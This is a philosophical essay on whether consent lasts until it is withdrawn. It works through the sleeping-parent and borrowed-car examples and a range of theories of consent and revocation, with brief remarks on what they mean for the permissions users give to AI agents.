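# Does consent last until it is withdrawn? The sleeping parent, the borrowed car and permissions given to software agents

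## What is the question, and where does the sleeping parent come from?

The sleeping parent is an example in the philosophy of consent, the part of ethics about how people give one another permission. A parent tells a teenager "you may take the car tonight", hands over the keys and falls asleep. The teenager then drives. Is the parent consenting during the drive? In one sense, it seems not, because a sleeping person makes no decisions and cannot answer a question. Yet the teenager still seems to have permission to take the car.

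Whether the permission holds while the parent sleeps depends on what it rests on. If it rests on an attitude that has to continue in the parent's mind, then anything that removes the attitude also removes the permission, including a silent change of heart that the teenager cannot notice. If it rests on what the parent said and did at nine o'clock, sleep does not affect it, and the open question is what would undo it. A teenager who wonders whether to ring home before setting off needs to know which account is right. So do the designers of AI agents, which are programs built on large AI models that act for people without step-by-step instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a user's consent traditionally covered one action and ended with it, whereas an AI agent may work through many steps while its user is absent.

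### Duties, permission and valid consent

The teenager starts with a duty to the parent not to take the parent's car. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, describes such duties as standing ones. Other people must not touch us, read our private information or use our property unless we release them. To consent is to use this power to release someone. The person who consents is the giver, and the person who may now act is the receiver. The receiver gets a permission, which means that an act that would have wronged the giver no longer does.

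Consent can release people only from duties they owe to the person who gives it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with a case close to the parent's, in which someone rushing to catch a flight asks to borrow a car and the owner agrees. The owner has temporarily waived the right that the borrower not take the car. Renzo adds that taking it might still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will struggle for days without transport. The parent's permission is limited in the same way, so a teenager who speeds wrongs the other people on the road, whatever the parent said.

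Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, calls the power to consent discretionary, meaning that people may use it on a whim or against their own interests. But they must be in a fit condition to use it, and Dougherty (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, sums up the usual conditions by asking in what respects the giver must be informed, free and competent. Manson shows why an outward gesture is not enough. If a man asks to kiss a woman's hand and she nods and offers it, he may kiss it, but not if she does so because he has threatened to kill her or is impersonating her lover. The conditions are stricter for some acts than for others. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, notes that a patient must know more before agreeing to surgery than a customer before agreeing to a haircut, and that someone agreeing to let another passenger brush past on a crowded bus needs to know far less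 still.

Consent requires competence, or capacity, which is the ability to understand and decide. A sleeping person lacks it, and there is agreement that a parent who mumbles "take the car" while dreaming has not given permission. The dispute is about whether losing capacity also affects consent that the parent gave while awake, informed and under no pressure.

Every consent has a scope, the range of acts, purposes, times and persons it covers. In Manson's example, a train passenger agrees that a stranger may take the empty seat beside her. Her agreement does not let a different stranger sit there or let the first one borrow her newspaper. "You may take the car tonight" is a one-off permission that covers this teenager, this car and this night. "Take the car whenever you need it" would be a standing permission, which allows repeated use and has no stated end. A teenager who uses a standing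 permission from March in November relies more on the earlier consent still holding than one who drives two hours after getting the keys.

A permission can end in two ways. The giver can take it back, which is called revocation or withdrawal. It can also lapse, which happens when the receiver has used it up, its time has run out, or a condition it depended on has failed. The permission for tonight has lapsed by breakfast, even if the parent never mentions it again.

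### An event or a continuing state

English uses "consent" for both an event and a continuing state. Marriage likewise involves both. A wedding is over in an afternoon, but the couple may stay married for decades, including while they sleep. If consent is an event, like the wedding, the parent consented at nine o'clock and only the permission continues into the night. The answer to the opening question is then "no, but the parent did consent, and that is enough". If consent is instead an attitude of willingness, it has to last as long as the permission does. Even then, sleep might not end it, since people keep many of their attitudes while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is in France.

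Some philosophers who place consent wholly in the mind still treat it as an event. On Manson's reading, when Larry Alexander writes of the "mental state" of consent, he means a mental act of waiving the right to object, not a condition that might simply happen to someone. Robert Goodin, the political philosopher who is the source of the car example, puts it more bluntly. In *Robert Goodin's "Consent Matters"* (2024), a short account of his own book, he writes that to consent is to do something, first inwardly and then outwardly, and that a person who has not done it has not consented.

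Sun separates prior consent, given well before an act, from present consent, given at the time of action. She concedes in a note that, strictly speaking, all consent comes before the act, if only by moments, so what she calls present consent is very recent prior consent. A teenager who gets a "yes" from an awake parent at the front door still does nearly all of the driving on consent that is minutes or hours old. Requiring consent and act to coincide would therefore rule out far more than the case of the sleeping parent. A workable requirement needs a limit on how old consent may become, or on what may happen between the consent and the act.

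### Where the example comes from

The example owes its role in computer science to Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. These researchers, from Utrecht and Delft, presented a formal model of consent at AAMAS, a conference on software agents, for settings in which people and programs need one another's permission. They set four requirements that any such model should meet:

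- Consent takes an outward act. A purely private decision does not count.
- Each consent belongs to a particular receiver, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these makes it a new consent.
- Consent must be feasible, in that the receiver can actually achieve the goal under its terms.
- Consent changes or ends only through actions that change or revoke it, however much time passes. They call this "temporality".

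Apeiron and colleagues illustrate temporality with a parent who consents to a child driving the car and then goes to sleep. They hold that the consent survives, "even though it is not continually given", because the parent gave it through an outward act, nobody has explicitly modified it, and the world has not changed in a way that prevents the child from driving.

Apeiron and colleagues credit the case to Goodin's article *Consent as an act of commitment* (2024), whose central idea matches the requirement. For Goodin, consent is a pair of commitments, one mental and one outward, that persist until an act of a similar sort undoes them. He defends the wider theory in a book, *Consent Matters* (2024). This report knows the example only through their retelling, which mentions just a parent, a child, a car and sleep. The keys, the teenager's age and the word "tonight" are additions that make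 the scope of the permission definite, and they should not be attributed to Goodin.

The finer details of that retelling may be unreliable, because Apeiron and colleagues also borrow a motorcycle example from Manson to illustrate feasibility, and their version differs from the original. In their version, an owner lets a friend ride a motorcycle that the owner knows is broken, so the ride can never happen. In Manson's version, the owner says yes to her boss while wrongly believing that the motorcycle doesn't work, and the boss starts it and rides off. Manson's story raises a different problem, which is whether an insincere "yes" counts when the receiver acts on it. The sleeping parent example may have been retold accurately, but an argument that depended on its exact wording would need support from Goodin's text.

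### Two claims in one requirement

The temporality requirement contains two claims. The first is that consent needs no renewal, so the parent does not have to keep giving it or give it again when the engine starts. The second is that consent ends only through an act of revocation or a change in the world. The second claim implies the first, because a failure to renew would be another way for consent to end. But someone could accept only the first, and think that the permission lasts through the night without renewal but would have ended if the parent had privately regretted it before falling asleep.

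The example supports the claim about renewal but gives little support to the claim about endings. Nothing happens in the story except sleep, so it can show only that sleep does not end consent. Testing the list of endings requires adding something to the story, such as an unspoken regret, a snowstorm the parent did not foresee, or a second outing the following evening. The second outing is already a problem for the requirement as worded, because a permission for tonight does not cover tomorrow, even without a separate act of revocation. One can reply that the parent set the limit by saying "tonight", so an act was responsible after all. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means counting the terms of the original consent among the things that can end it.

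The "change in the world" that Apeiron and colleagues mention is one that *prevents* the child from driving. A flat battery would qualify. Black ice or the cancellation of the party the child was going to would not, because the child could still drive. Changes like these, which might have led the parent to say no, are a different and much wider category. Even a flat battery may not end the permission. If a neighbour arrives with jump leads at half past nine, it would be odd to insist that the teenager wake the parent and ask again. It is more natural to say that the permission was there all along, but the teenager could not use it for half an hour.

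### Persistence, renewal and the position between them

On the persistence view, consent holds without renewal until the giver revokes it or it lapses. Ordinary life seems to depend on something like this. Renzo's examples of what consent is good for include letting a neighbour into the flat to water the plants while the owner is away. The arrangement would be useless if the neighbour needed the owner's attention at each visit, and the same goes for lending a car to someone who will be out after the lender's bedtime.

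Philosophers have also tried to explain consent by comparing it with other ways of changing what people owe each other. Renzo reports that Tom Dougherty models it on promising, which creates a duty where consent removes one, while Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan model it on abandoning property. Renzo finds the method unhelpful because each side picks a comparison that already assumes its answer to whether consent has to be communicated. The choice of comparison hardly matters for how long consent lasts, since a promise still binds someone who has fallen asleep and an abandoned suitcase stays abandoned overnight. Neither comparison supports the view that consent must be renewed.

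On the renewal view, consent must be present, or the giver must confirm it again, when the permitted act takes place. Its appeal is that givers can usually change their minds. As Healey describes the common view, consent is valuable partly because people have control through giving *and withdrawing* it, whether for a car loan or an operation. A sleeping person temporarily cannot withdraw it. *Promises and Consent* (2025) concludes that, for acts that require consent in the moment, the giver may revoke at any time and the receiver ought to check that the earlier consent still stands before going ahead. This could mean that the permission is not in force until the giver confirms it. It could also mean that the permission persists but the receiver has a further duty to check, in which case someone who fails to check does wrong but still acts with consent. Neither version is a rule for every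 permission. If either applied to the car, the teenager would have to wake the parent to confirm a permission the parent had already given.

The middle position is that how long consent lasts depends on what is at stake. Sun's work gives this some support by analogy, though she writes about revoking consent rather than renewing it. She argues that consent to what others do to one's body must always remain revocable. She declines to extend the argument to property, where she thinks different norms probably apply, since a gift, for instance, can be consent that the giver may not take back. If the rules for taking consent back differ between a body and a car, the rules for how long it lasts may differ too.

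Anyone who takes that step has to say which stakes count. Lending the car is a minor matter as far as the parent's property goes, but a teenager driving at night can kill someone. Sun defines consent as high-stakes when the act would be a serious moral wrong without it. By that definition, the stakes depend on how seriously taking the car without permission would wrong the parent, not on how dangerous the drive is.

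## Must the giver still be willing at the moment the permission is used?

How long a permission should last may vary with the stakes, but whether it can last without the giver's attention depends on what consent is. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, sorts the answers into two schools. On what he calls the Mental View, consent lies entirely in the giver's will, while on the Behavioral View it requires some outward behaviour, with or without an attitude behind it. The Mental View can account for the sleeping parent fairly easily, even though a sleeper seems to have no thoughts about cars. The schools really divide over a parent who has second thoughts before falling asleep and tells nobody.

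### Consent in the mind

Ferzan's *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* defends the mental-state account. She argues that before one person touches another, morality requires only that the other has made an inner choice to allow it, a decision that "this is okay with me". She thinks this choice is something we do, even though it happens in the mind, just as we add two and two, pick an ice cream flavour or decide how long to spend on an article without any outward sign. She therefore finds it unfair to ask whether consent is something we do or something we feel, as though a mental-state account had to answer "feel". A parent who decides to let the teenager have the car has likewise done something before saying a word.

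Mentalists disagree about which mental state consent requires. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd identifies consent with intending that the receiver do the act. Manson raises two objections in *Permissive consent*. People often consent reluctantly because the other options are worse, so a parent can lend the car while hoping that the teenager stays in. It is also puzzling how anyone could intend another person's action rather than just wish for it.

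Peter Westen, another legal theorist, describes acquiescence as "a felt willingness to agree with" what someone else proposes. Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity* quotes this as a typical statement of the mental-state account. But Ferzan explains that Westen distinguishes the bare state of mind from its outward expression, and both from consent given with enough freedom and information. Only this last kind changes what other people may do, and someone with a knife at their throat can acquiesce without giving it. Manson therefore warns against counting Westen as a mentalist about the consent that creates permissions.

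In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) offers what she calls a toy theory of consent as an attitude: a giver mentally consents to an act if the giver is not opposed to it. The theory divides the giver's ranking of possible outcomes into those the giver wants or doesn't mind and, lower down, those the giver opposes. Keiser allows that people may prefer things they do not consent to and consent to things they would rather avoid. The theory is useful here because a ranking can last for years without anyone thinking about it.

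In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) holds that to consent is to waive one's objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of the waiver. If he means a mental act, as Manson reads him, consent happens at a particular time rather than continuing like the kind of attitude Keiser describes.

A case of Hurtig's shows how easily the act of consenting is confused with the state of being willing. Two people can communicate only by post, and one writes to ask whether he may stay at the other's house in a fortnight. The host reads the letter and posts a yes on Monday, and the guest reads the reply on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that the host consented on Monday and that the guest found out on Wednesday. He rightly takes this to count against the view that consent happens only when the receiver learns of it. "Monday" is the natural answer if consent is something the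 host did. But Hurtig also defines the mental-state account as the view that to consent is to *be in* a certain state of mind, and on that definition the answer is odd, because a host who stayed willing was in that state on Tuesday too.

### What sleep rules out

The argument that a parent's consent lapses during sleep also applies to a parent who is awake but thinking about something else. According to the argument, consent is in the parent's mind, so there is none during a dreamless sleep, and a teenager who starts the engine then takes the car without permission. A parent watching football isn't thinking about the car either, so the permission would end at kick-off, return if the parent thought about the car at half-time, and end again when play resumed. Anyone who rejects this result has to explain what keeps consent going while a waking parent's mind is elsewhere, and whatever does that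 can probably keep it going during sleep.

If consent is a continuing attitude, a sleeping parent can still be willing, because a preference about the car can last through the night just as a belief about Paris does. The attitude that matters is the one the parent had when they went to bed. Whether they would say yes if woken is the wrong test, because someone woken at two in the morning might say no to anything.

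Lasting consent is even easier to explain if consent is a completed mental act, because only the act's effect has to last, as a marriage lasts after the wedding. If the parent waived the objection at nine o'clock, it stays waived until something reverses that.

These two answers differ when the giver has forgotten the permission, but not when the giver is merely asleep. Suppose a parent gave a standing permission in March and has forgotten it by November. On Alexander's account the permission can still stand, because the parent did make the waiver in March. It is harder to say that the parent is still willing. On Keiser's simple model there may be consent anyway, because she requires only that the giver not be opposed, but then a parent who had never thought about the matter might also count as consenting. A defender of the attitude view who requires something more positive than non-opposition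 will have more trouble with long gaps and poor memories than with sleep.

So sleep refutes only the view that consent requires the giver to be consciously willing at the moment of the act. Clear examples of anyone holding this view are hard to find. Westen's phrase "felt willingness" comes closest, but it may describe only how willingness feels when the giver attends to it. Taken literally, the view would also mean that nobody could consent to an operation performed under general anaesthetic.

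Apeiron and colleagues explain the sleeping parent's continuing consent partly by pointing out that the parent gave it through an outward act. This may be right, but the example doesn't support their explanation over the alternatives, because Alexander can say that the permission lasts through the night without mentioning anything the parent said aloud.

### Consent as outward behaviour

Dougherty holds that consent always takes public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour has to be communication. His opponents raise a case in which Jane wants Jim at her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Dougherty replies that the case fits his view, because Jane has expressed her decision in public behaviour, and a party invitation is a low-stakes matter for which he never required communication. By the same standard,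 a parent who says to an older child "tell your sister she can have the car" and goes to bed may have done enough to consent, even if the message never arrives.

The example comes from Alexander, Hurd and Westen's *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016). They accept that a promise does not count as one until the other person hears of it, but deny that the same is true of consent.

*The possibility of consent* (Owens 2011) gives one reason to look beyond the giver's current wishes: people have an interest in controlling the rights and obligations that hold between them. As Renzo reports Owens's view, choice gives us control over what happens to us, while consent gives us control over whether it wrongs us. A parent may dread the drive and still want it not to count as a wrong. If Owens is right, the parent's consent does not depend on feeling favourable about the drive at ten o'clock.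 This does not settle whether consent must be expressed outwardly. Renzo accepts that people have this interest, but argues that they control their own permissions most fully if a decision alone is enough for consent, since messages can go astray.

*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) sets a stricter condition. It argues, against most philosophers who write on the subject, that the receiver gains a permission only by recognising that the giver has consented. On this view, the duty not to take someone's car without consent includes a duty to treat their consent as a constraint on what one does. A person who takes the car unaware that the owner has consented hasn't treated consent as a constraint, and so violates the duty. Manson disagrees. In one of his cases, an owner leaves a note inviting a friend to take her motorcycle for a spin, and the friend takes it without seeing the note. Manson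 says the friend is to blame but has not wronged the owner.

The stricter condition, that the teenager must recognize the permission, has a surprising result for the sleeping parent. Suppose the parent leaves a note on the kitchen table saying the teenager can use the car, and is asleep by nine. The teenager comes home and reads it at ten. On this view the permission begins at ten, so it could begin and end while the parent is asleep. Philosophers who put the most weight on the exchange between the two people are therefore the least able to require the giver to be awake.

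### Between mind and behaviour

Many philosophers hold a hybrid account, on which consent is a mental act together with an outward sign of it. Manson argues that this account shares the mentalists' basic mistake of treating the words as a report of something already complete in the mind.

His argument borrows from the philosopher David Enoch an account of how one person can give another a reason to act. Suppose two people are walking together under an umbrella and one remarks that the rain has stopped. The other now has a reason to lower the umbrella, but the remark only brought to light a reason that was already waiting for drier weather. A colonel's order to attack is different. The colonel intends to give the soldiers a reason that they did not have before, intends them to recognise this intention, and intends the new reason to depend on their recognising it. (A dictator's son with no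 rank may also get soldiers to attack, because they fear his father. Manson calls that a threat, not an order.)

Manson thinks that consent has the same structure as the colonel's order, except that it removes a reason instead of adding one. When the parent says "you may take the car", they are trying to release the teenager from a duty by getting the teenager to recognise that intention. Nobody can try to do this wholly in private, so the parent cannot complete the act of consent in their head. The attempt need not succeed, as the unread note shows. Behaviour alone is not enough either. A colonel who accidentally sends a prepared "attack now" message has given no order, though the troops who obey it are not to blame.

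A mentalist can reply that orders are a bad comparison because they impose duties, which people need to hear about, whereas consent only lifts a duty. Manson answers that calling off the attack also lifts a duty, yet it would be odd if the colonel could do that just by deciding to. That seems right about armies. It is less certain that all duties work like military ones, and Renzo has a case that suggests some don't.

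Renzo imagines a father watching through a security camera as his estranged son prepares to take money from the father's car. The father can't contact him but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo argues that the son acts badly and shows disrespect but does not steal. If consent is valuable because it lets people control whether others wrong them, an account that leaves the father with that control serves that purpose better than one that doesn't. Renzo admits that the case is unusual and that some readers would call it forgiveness, so he rests his argument on what consent is for rather than on reactions to the story.

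Even so, Renzo thinks something has gone wrong. The father has fitted his will to what the son was going to do anyway, when the son should have let his father's will guide him. Renzo calls this defective consent. In full consent, the giver has formed the relevant mental state *and* the receiver responds to signs of it. Defective consent still removes the duty but leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder. The son might owe an apology or explanation, or perhaps ought to return the money, although the father has no right to demand any of this.

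A teenager who asks for the car, hears "yes" and takes the keys has full consent. She has defective consent if she takes the keys without asking while the parent watches from the landing, thinks "oh, let her" and goes back to bed. The parent sleeps through the drive in both cases, but that would make no difference to Renzo's verdicts. They depend on whether she was paying attention to the parent's will when she took the keys.

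### A change of mind that nobody hears

Now change the story. At nine the parent says yes and means it. At half past nine, in bed, the parent remembers that the teenager scraped a gatepost last month, decides against the whole idea, means to get up and say so, and falls asleep. The teenager drives off at ten. Most of the accounts imply an answer about whether the permission still holds:

- If consent is a continuing attitude, the permission ended at half past nine, when the willingness did.
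- If consent is a completed mental act, it depends on what went through the parent's mind. Regret alone leaves the earlier waiver in place. A decision to withdraw would seem to cancel it, because it would be arbitrary to let the mind waive an objection unaided but not reinstate it.
- On the communicative account, the permission still holds, because the parent has communicated nothing since "yes". Manson's account has the same result, as the parent has done nothing that aims at the teenager's recognition.
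- The hybrid account has no settled answer. It requires a mental act and an outward sign for consent to come about, and this leaves open whether the mental part must also last.

Mentalists can make their answer easier to accept by separating wrongdoing from blame. Alexander allows that outward signs can affect how culpable someone is, even though they do not determine whether there was consent. Ferzan gives two examples of the general distinction. A driver who accidentally runs someone over does wrong but is not to blame. Someone who shoots a person to kill them, not knowing they are already dead, is to blame but has not committed the wrong of killing. Mentalists can likewise say that the teenager who leaves at ten wrongs the parent but is not to blame, having had every reason to think the answer was still yes.

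The distinction is harder to accept in the opposite case, where someone is inwardly willing but says no. Manson describes a woman who would like a suitor to kiss her hand and has inwardly dropped any objection. She then notices a richer suitor watching and says "No, you may not". The first man kisses her hand anyway. If consent is wholly mental, he is to blame but has not wronged her. Manson replies that going against someone's explicit refusal plainly does wrong them, because it fails to respect their authority to decide. Some of his opponents accept that the kiss did not wrong her. As Dougherty notes, philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about uncommunicated consent, sometimes about the same case, so another example is unlikely to settle the matter.

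It is better to ask, as Renzo does, what the power to consent is for. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral risk and communicating consent*, observes that if I need a mug and you want to lend me yours, it is important that you be able to let me know. Renzo similarly argues that the receiver, here the teenager, has a strong interest in knowing which duties she owes, since otherwise she may do wrong through no fault of her own. He concludes that there must be limits on when a giver can revoke consent by thought alone, but not that consent has to be communicated. For example, if a car's owner no longer wants someone to take it but deliberately lets them go on believing that they may, the owner has no power to revoke and forfeits the claim that the other person not take it. Otherwise people could turn others into wrongdoers just by lying about what they want.

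The parent who nods off has not deceived anyone on purpose, so this limit does not strictly apply. Renzo says in a note that forfeiture may also cover some cases of unintentional misleading, but not which ones. His reason for the limit seems to apply to the sleeping parent too. He wants receivers to have a fair chance of avoiding wrongdoing, and the teenager has no more chance of avoiding it when the parent falls asleep than when the parent keeps quiet out of spite. Renzo does give little weight to the estranged son's interest in knowing whether he is stealing, but unlike the teenager, who asked, the son never tried to find out what his father wanted.

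The mentalist's own reply about orders supports a different argument. If orders need communicating because they put people under duties, then taking back consent should need communicating too, since it puts the teenager, who was free to drive at nine, under a duty not to drive at ten. Manson himself notes the likeness between the power to revoke consent and the power to command. So a mentalist who uses that reply to show that consent can be given silently has a reason to deny that it can be taken back silently. The mentalist could answer that revocation creates no new duty and only lets the old one return, and that nobody ever had to announce the old one. This is a fair answer, but the teenager could know about the old duty just from knowing that the car was someone else's, whereas she has no way of knowing that the duty returned at half past nine.

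The parent's private wishes can still matter. Keiser argues that mental and behavioural consent each have moral force of their own, and that which of them matters, and how much, depends on the context. Acting against someone's wishes can wrong them, and acting without good evidence of their wishes can expose them to a risk of being wronged, which is objectionable even when no further harm follows. The teenager acts against the parent's wishes but has good evidence that the parent is willing, which explains why people may feel pulled both ways. Keiser also thinks the hybrid account is wrong to combine these two ways of creating a permission into one. But her pluralism does not by itself settle whether a wish that nobody could detect is enough to undo a permission to borrow a car.

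For the car, the reasons on the teenager's side seem stronger. She asked, got a sincere answer and could not have learned that it had changed, whereas the parent could have called down the stairs. Renzo makes a remark that might seem to weaken this. He points out that people can change their minds just after communicating consent as well as just before, so that changes of mind are no special problem for mentalists. That is true as far as it goes. But the two schools disagree about who bears the cost of such a change. If consent is outward, the parent has to speak up or put up with the drive. If it is inward, the teenager may do wrong without knowing it. (It does not follow that the same answer is right for acts on a sleeper's body.)

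### Goodin's two commitments

Goodin says that consent consists of two acts of commitment, one inner and one outer. This makes his account look like another hybrid, but he rejects that description. Some philosophers say that consent is a state of mind, others that it is a communication, and many that it is both, whereas Goodin says that it is neither.

The first act is mental and commits the parent to themselves. The second is outward, usually something the parent says, and commits the parent to the teenager. The content of both is permission for the teenager to do what would otherwise be wrong. On the hybrid account, the words signal a mental act, whereas for Goodin they make a further commitment, to a different person. He can therefore answer Manson's complaint, because he need not treat "you may take the car" as a report of anything.

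Either act can occur without the other. Goodin discusses a hunger striker who inwardly wants assisted feeding but cannot say so, for fear of betraying the other strikers. He also describes the reverse case, in which Jack says something that leads Jill to believe, reasonably but mistakenly, that he consents. Jack never intended to consent, so there is no genuine consent. It is also not enough that someone *should* have consented. A parent who unreasonably refuses to lend the car has still refused, and the teenager may not act as though the parent had agreed.

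Goodin thinks that such commitments last until a similar act undoes them. This is plausible because a commitment settles a question until someone reopens it. A person who decides on Sunday to cook on Tuesday doesn't need to decide again on Monday. The parent can end the inner commitment by reconsidering and deciding otherwise, but the outer one was made to the teenager, so ending it takes some further act directed at her. Falling asleep is neither a decision nor a message, so it leaves both commitments in place.

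The silent change of mind is harder for Goodin, because the parent has withdrawn the inner commitment but not the outer one. If genuine consent requires both to remain in force, it ended at half past nine, but if it requires only that the parent once made both, it lasts until the parent speaks. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Goodin also covers people like Jack, who only appear to have consented. If Jack knew, or should have known, how Jill would take his words, he should be treated as if he had consented. He ought to let her go ahead, or at least compensate her for the reasonable costs of relying on him. If he misled her fraudulently, he has forfeited the rights he pretended to waive, which is close to Renzo's view of the deceitful car owner. If he made an honest or careless mistake, he may take back the apparent consent, but he owes her something for her costs. So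 on either reading, the teenager who leaves at ten has a good answer to a parent who complains in the morning.

It seems doubtful that any of this is a commitment, because the parent can withdraw the permission at any time before the drive by saying so. A promise would not be a promise if the person who made it could cancel it at will. It is natural to think the same of commitments, and to conclude that the parent who says "you may take the car" has not bound themselves to anything. The worry is greater for the inner commitment, because the parent is the only person involved and can release themselves without saying anything.

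Part of the reply is that the giver is not entirely free to withdraw consent. Goodin holds that it would be wrong to revoke consent after the other person has done the act, and that someone who revokes it earlier must at least compensate the other person for what they reasonably spent preparing to act on it. If the teenager has paid for parking at a concert and the parent changes their mind at a quarter to ten, the parent owes her the price of the parking. The parent would not owe her this if giving permission had not bound them at all.

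This reply is weaker than it looks, because Goodin says Jack owes compensation too, though Jack never consented. If people owe compensation both for withdrawing real consent and for correcting a false appearance of it, the debt seems to come from the other person's reliance, not from any commitment. So one could accept everything Goodin says about compensation and still doubt that consent commits anyone.

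A better reply is that someone can have a commitment even if they are free to end it. A tenant who can give notice at any time still owes rent for a month in which they did nothing. Likewise, the parent can change their mind, but only a further act ends the commitment, so a passing mood or a night's sleep does not. This is much weaker than a promise, and "commitment" may be too strong a word for it. But it is enough for the case of the sleeping parent, where the difficulty was that the parent had stopped doing anything.

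## Why can consent be taken back, and what counts as taking it back?

A parent who has told a teenager she may take the car can still say no before she leaves, and she then has to leave it behind. But if the parent has promised to drive her to a concert, having second thoughts isn't enough to get out of it. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why consent and promises differ in this way. We can imagine a practice in which consent worked like a promise and nobody could take back a "yes", and it isn't obvious why we don't have one.

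In Dougherty's main examples, it would be wrong to act on consent that someone has taken back, even though they will later change their mind again. Alfred has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he worries that he isn't cool enough for one and says he has changed his mind. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at this point and later recovers it, so Alfred will end up saying that the piercing would have been fine. Bethany told an acquaintance last week that he could take a shortcut across her lawn today, but she took back the offer yesterday because she wrongly believed he had stolen her garden gnome. He can prove who the real thief is, and he knows she will change her mind again.

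In both cases the refusal is the answer the person is least likely to stand by. Alfred favours the piercing before and afterwards, and Bethany has her facts wrong. So the reason we defer to people's latest decisions can't be that those are always their best ones.

Dougherty holds that, outside binding contracts, we must respect a person's "well-formed present dissent" even if they gave well-formed consent in the past. Dissent is well-formed if the person is in a suitable state of mind when they refuse. The exception for contracts covers leases that a landlord cannot cancel, and jobs that entitle employees to some notice before they lose access to company property. Other considerations can outweigh the duty to respect dissent, so someone running from a violent mob may cross a lawn even if its owner refuses. With these qualifications, Dougherty cannot think of a case in which earlier consent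 overrides a present refusal.

### Explanations that fail

The distress of having your wishes overridden may explain why Alfred is wronged, but it doesn't explain why Bethany is, because she could be out all day and never learn that anyone had crossed her lawn.

People probably often consent on the unspoken condition that they don't change their minds, but Alfred's power to stop the piercing can't come from that condition. Even if he had said "pierce it whatever I tell you on the day", his friend would still have to stop when he said no.

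Many people would appeal to autonomy here, which explains why the decision about Alfred's ear has to be his, but not why this morning's decision counts for more than last week's. Dougherty points out that Alfred also made a decision when he made the appointment. Someone who keeps a promise or sticks to a plan is acting on a past decision and is no less self-governing for it.

A good explanation therefore has to give the present some special importance, but not so much that past promises stop binding. Some philosophers think that only the present is real. If that made past consent worthless, it would make past promises worthless too. The idea that a life is a series of stages, each with its own moral standing, has a similar problem. It implies that last week's Alfred could no more consent for today's Alfred than for Bethany. But then he also couldn't bind today's Alfred with a promise, just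 as he can't bind Bethany with one. The idea also implies that nobody could validly agree to a tattoo they would later regret, because a later stage who never agreed would have to wear it. Saying instead that the present stage simply has the authority to speak for the whole person restates what needed explaining.

A simpler explanation is based on how consent differs from a promise. Räty (2024) notes in *The Value of Uptake* that, according to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. A promise gives something to someone else, whereas consent only sets aside one's own claim, which may be why the person who consented can reclaim it. But people can also set claims aside for good. Someone who abandons a suitcase can't demand it back from whoever has since taken it home. So this explanation still needs a reason why consent is less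 final than abandonment.

### Flexibility and mistakes

Dougherty concludes that no feature of the individual act explains why we must respect a change of mind, and instead asks which rule would serve people best. The candidates are the principle of present dissent and a rule of "initial consent", under which a valid "yes" defeats any later "no".

The first reason to let people take back consent is flexibility. Over time people usually learn more, and their values often improve. They also make mistakes about whom to trust. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, gives his boyfriend permission to enter Antonio's home at any time, and the two later become bitter enemies. Under the initial-consent rule, Antonio could not keep him out.

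The two rules differ less than this suggests, because people can work around either one. If consent were irrevocable, Bethany could make her consent to the shortcut conditional on still wanting to allow it on the day. Since consent is revocable, Alfred can commit himself by promising not to withdraw it, or by promising to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. Dougherty thinks forgetting to add a condition is worse than failing to commit oneself, since the first mistake gives other people unwanted access to one's body or home, but admits that this is partly speculation about how people would behave under a rule they have never lived with.

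The rules differ more on the second consideration, how easily people can follow them. After some drinks in a bar, Maria invites Daniel home for sex, but by the time they arrive she has changed her mind and tells him so. Under the initial-consent rule, whether he had her consent would depend on whether her words in the bar were conditional. They might disagree about what she had meant, both having been drinking, and Daniel might have some reason to trust his own memory over hers. Under the present-dissent rule, he does not have her consent once she says "no". This rule is also easier to enforce, because a man who ignored a clear refusal could not defend himself in court by saying he remembered the earlier conversation differently.

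This explanation makes sense of the exception for contracts. A written lease records what the landlord agreed to, which leaves little room for error. A tenant also relies heavily on being able to stay, while the landlord loses relatively little by waiting. But as Dougherty says, the explanation is incomplete without a wider moral theory on which a rule's usefulness makes it binding. Alfred's friend could accept that the rule is useful in general and still ask why he should follow it today, when he knows that Alfred will be sorry.

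The argument from mistakes is also weaker for cars than for bodies. Someone about to touch another person is with them and can ask, while someone who has borrowed a car is usually somewhere else. An hour into the drive, the teenager can remember the parent's "yes" but may have no quick way to find out what the parent thinks now. The case for letting people revoke a loan therefore rests mostly on flexibility.

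### A giver who says neither yes nor no

Dougherty's principle determines which answer counts when someone has given two. A sleeping parent expresses no dissent, so the principle doesn't require the teenager to stay at home. That doesn't show that she may drive, because the principle doesn't determine whether a single old answer is enough.

Dougherty's article uses "present dissent" and "present consent" as though they named the same rule. This makes no difference for Alfred and Bethany, who have both said no. But a sleeping parent has not said no, and may not be presently consenting either. The teenager may go if she needs only the absence of dissent, but perhaps not if she needs present consent.

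Much depends on what "present" means. Suppose Bethany is napping when her acquaintance reaches the lawn. She isn't refusing at that moment, but her refusal has to last through the nap, because it would be absurd if last week's permission came back into force whenever she dozed off. Dougherty remarks that people who think of consent as communication will say Bethany's consent is missing because her *most recent* communication was a refusal. If "present" means "most recent and not taken back", the sleeping parent's present answer is "yes".

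A defender of the renewal view could accept that refusals last and still deny that permissions do. They could argue that the lawn and the car are off limits by default, so the duty to leave them alone applies whenever nobody is actively consenting. Answering this requires a further argument, which Dougherty's method of comparing rules can supply, although Dougherty doesn't use it for this purpose.

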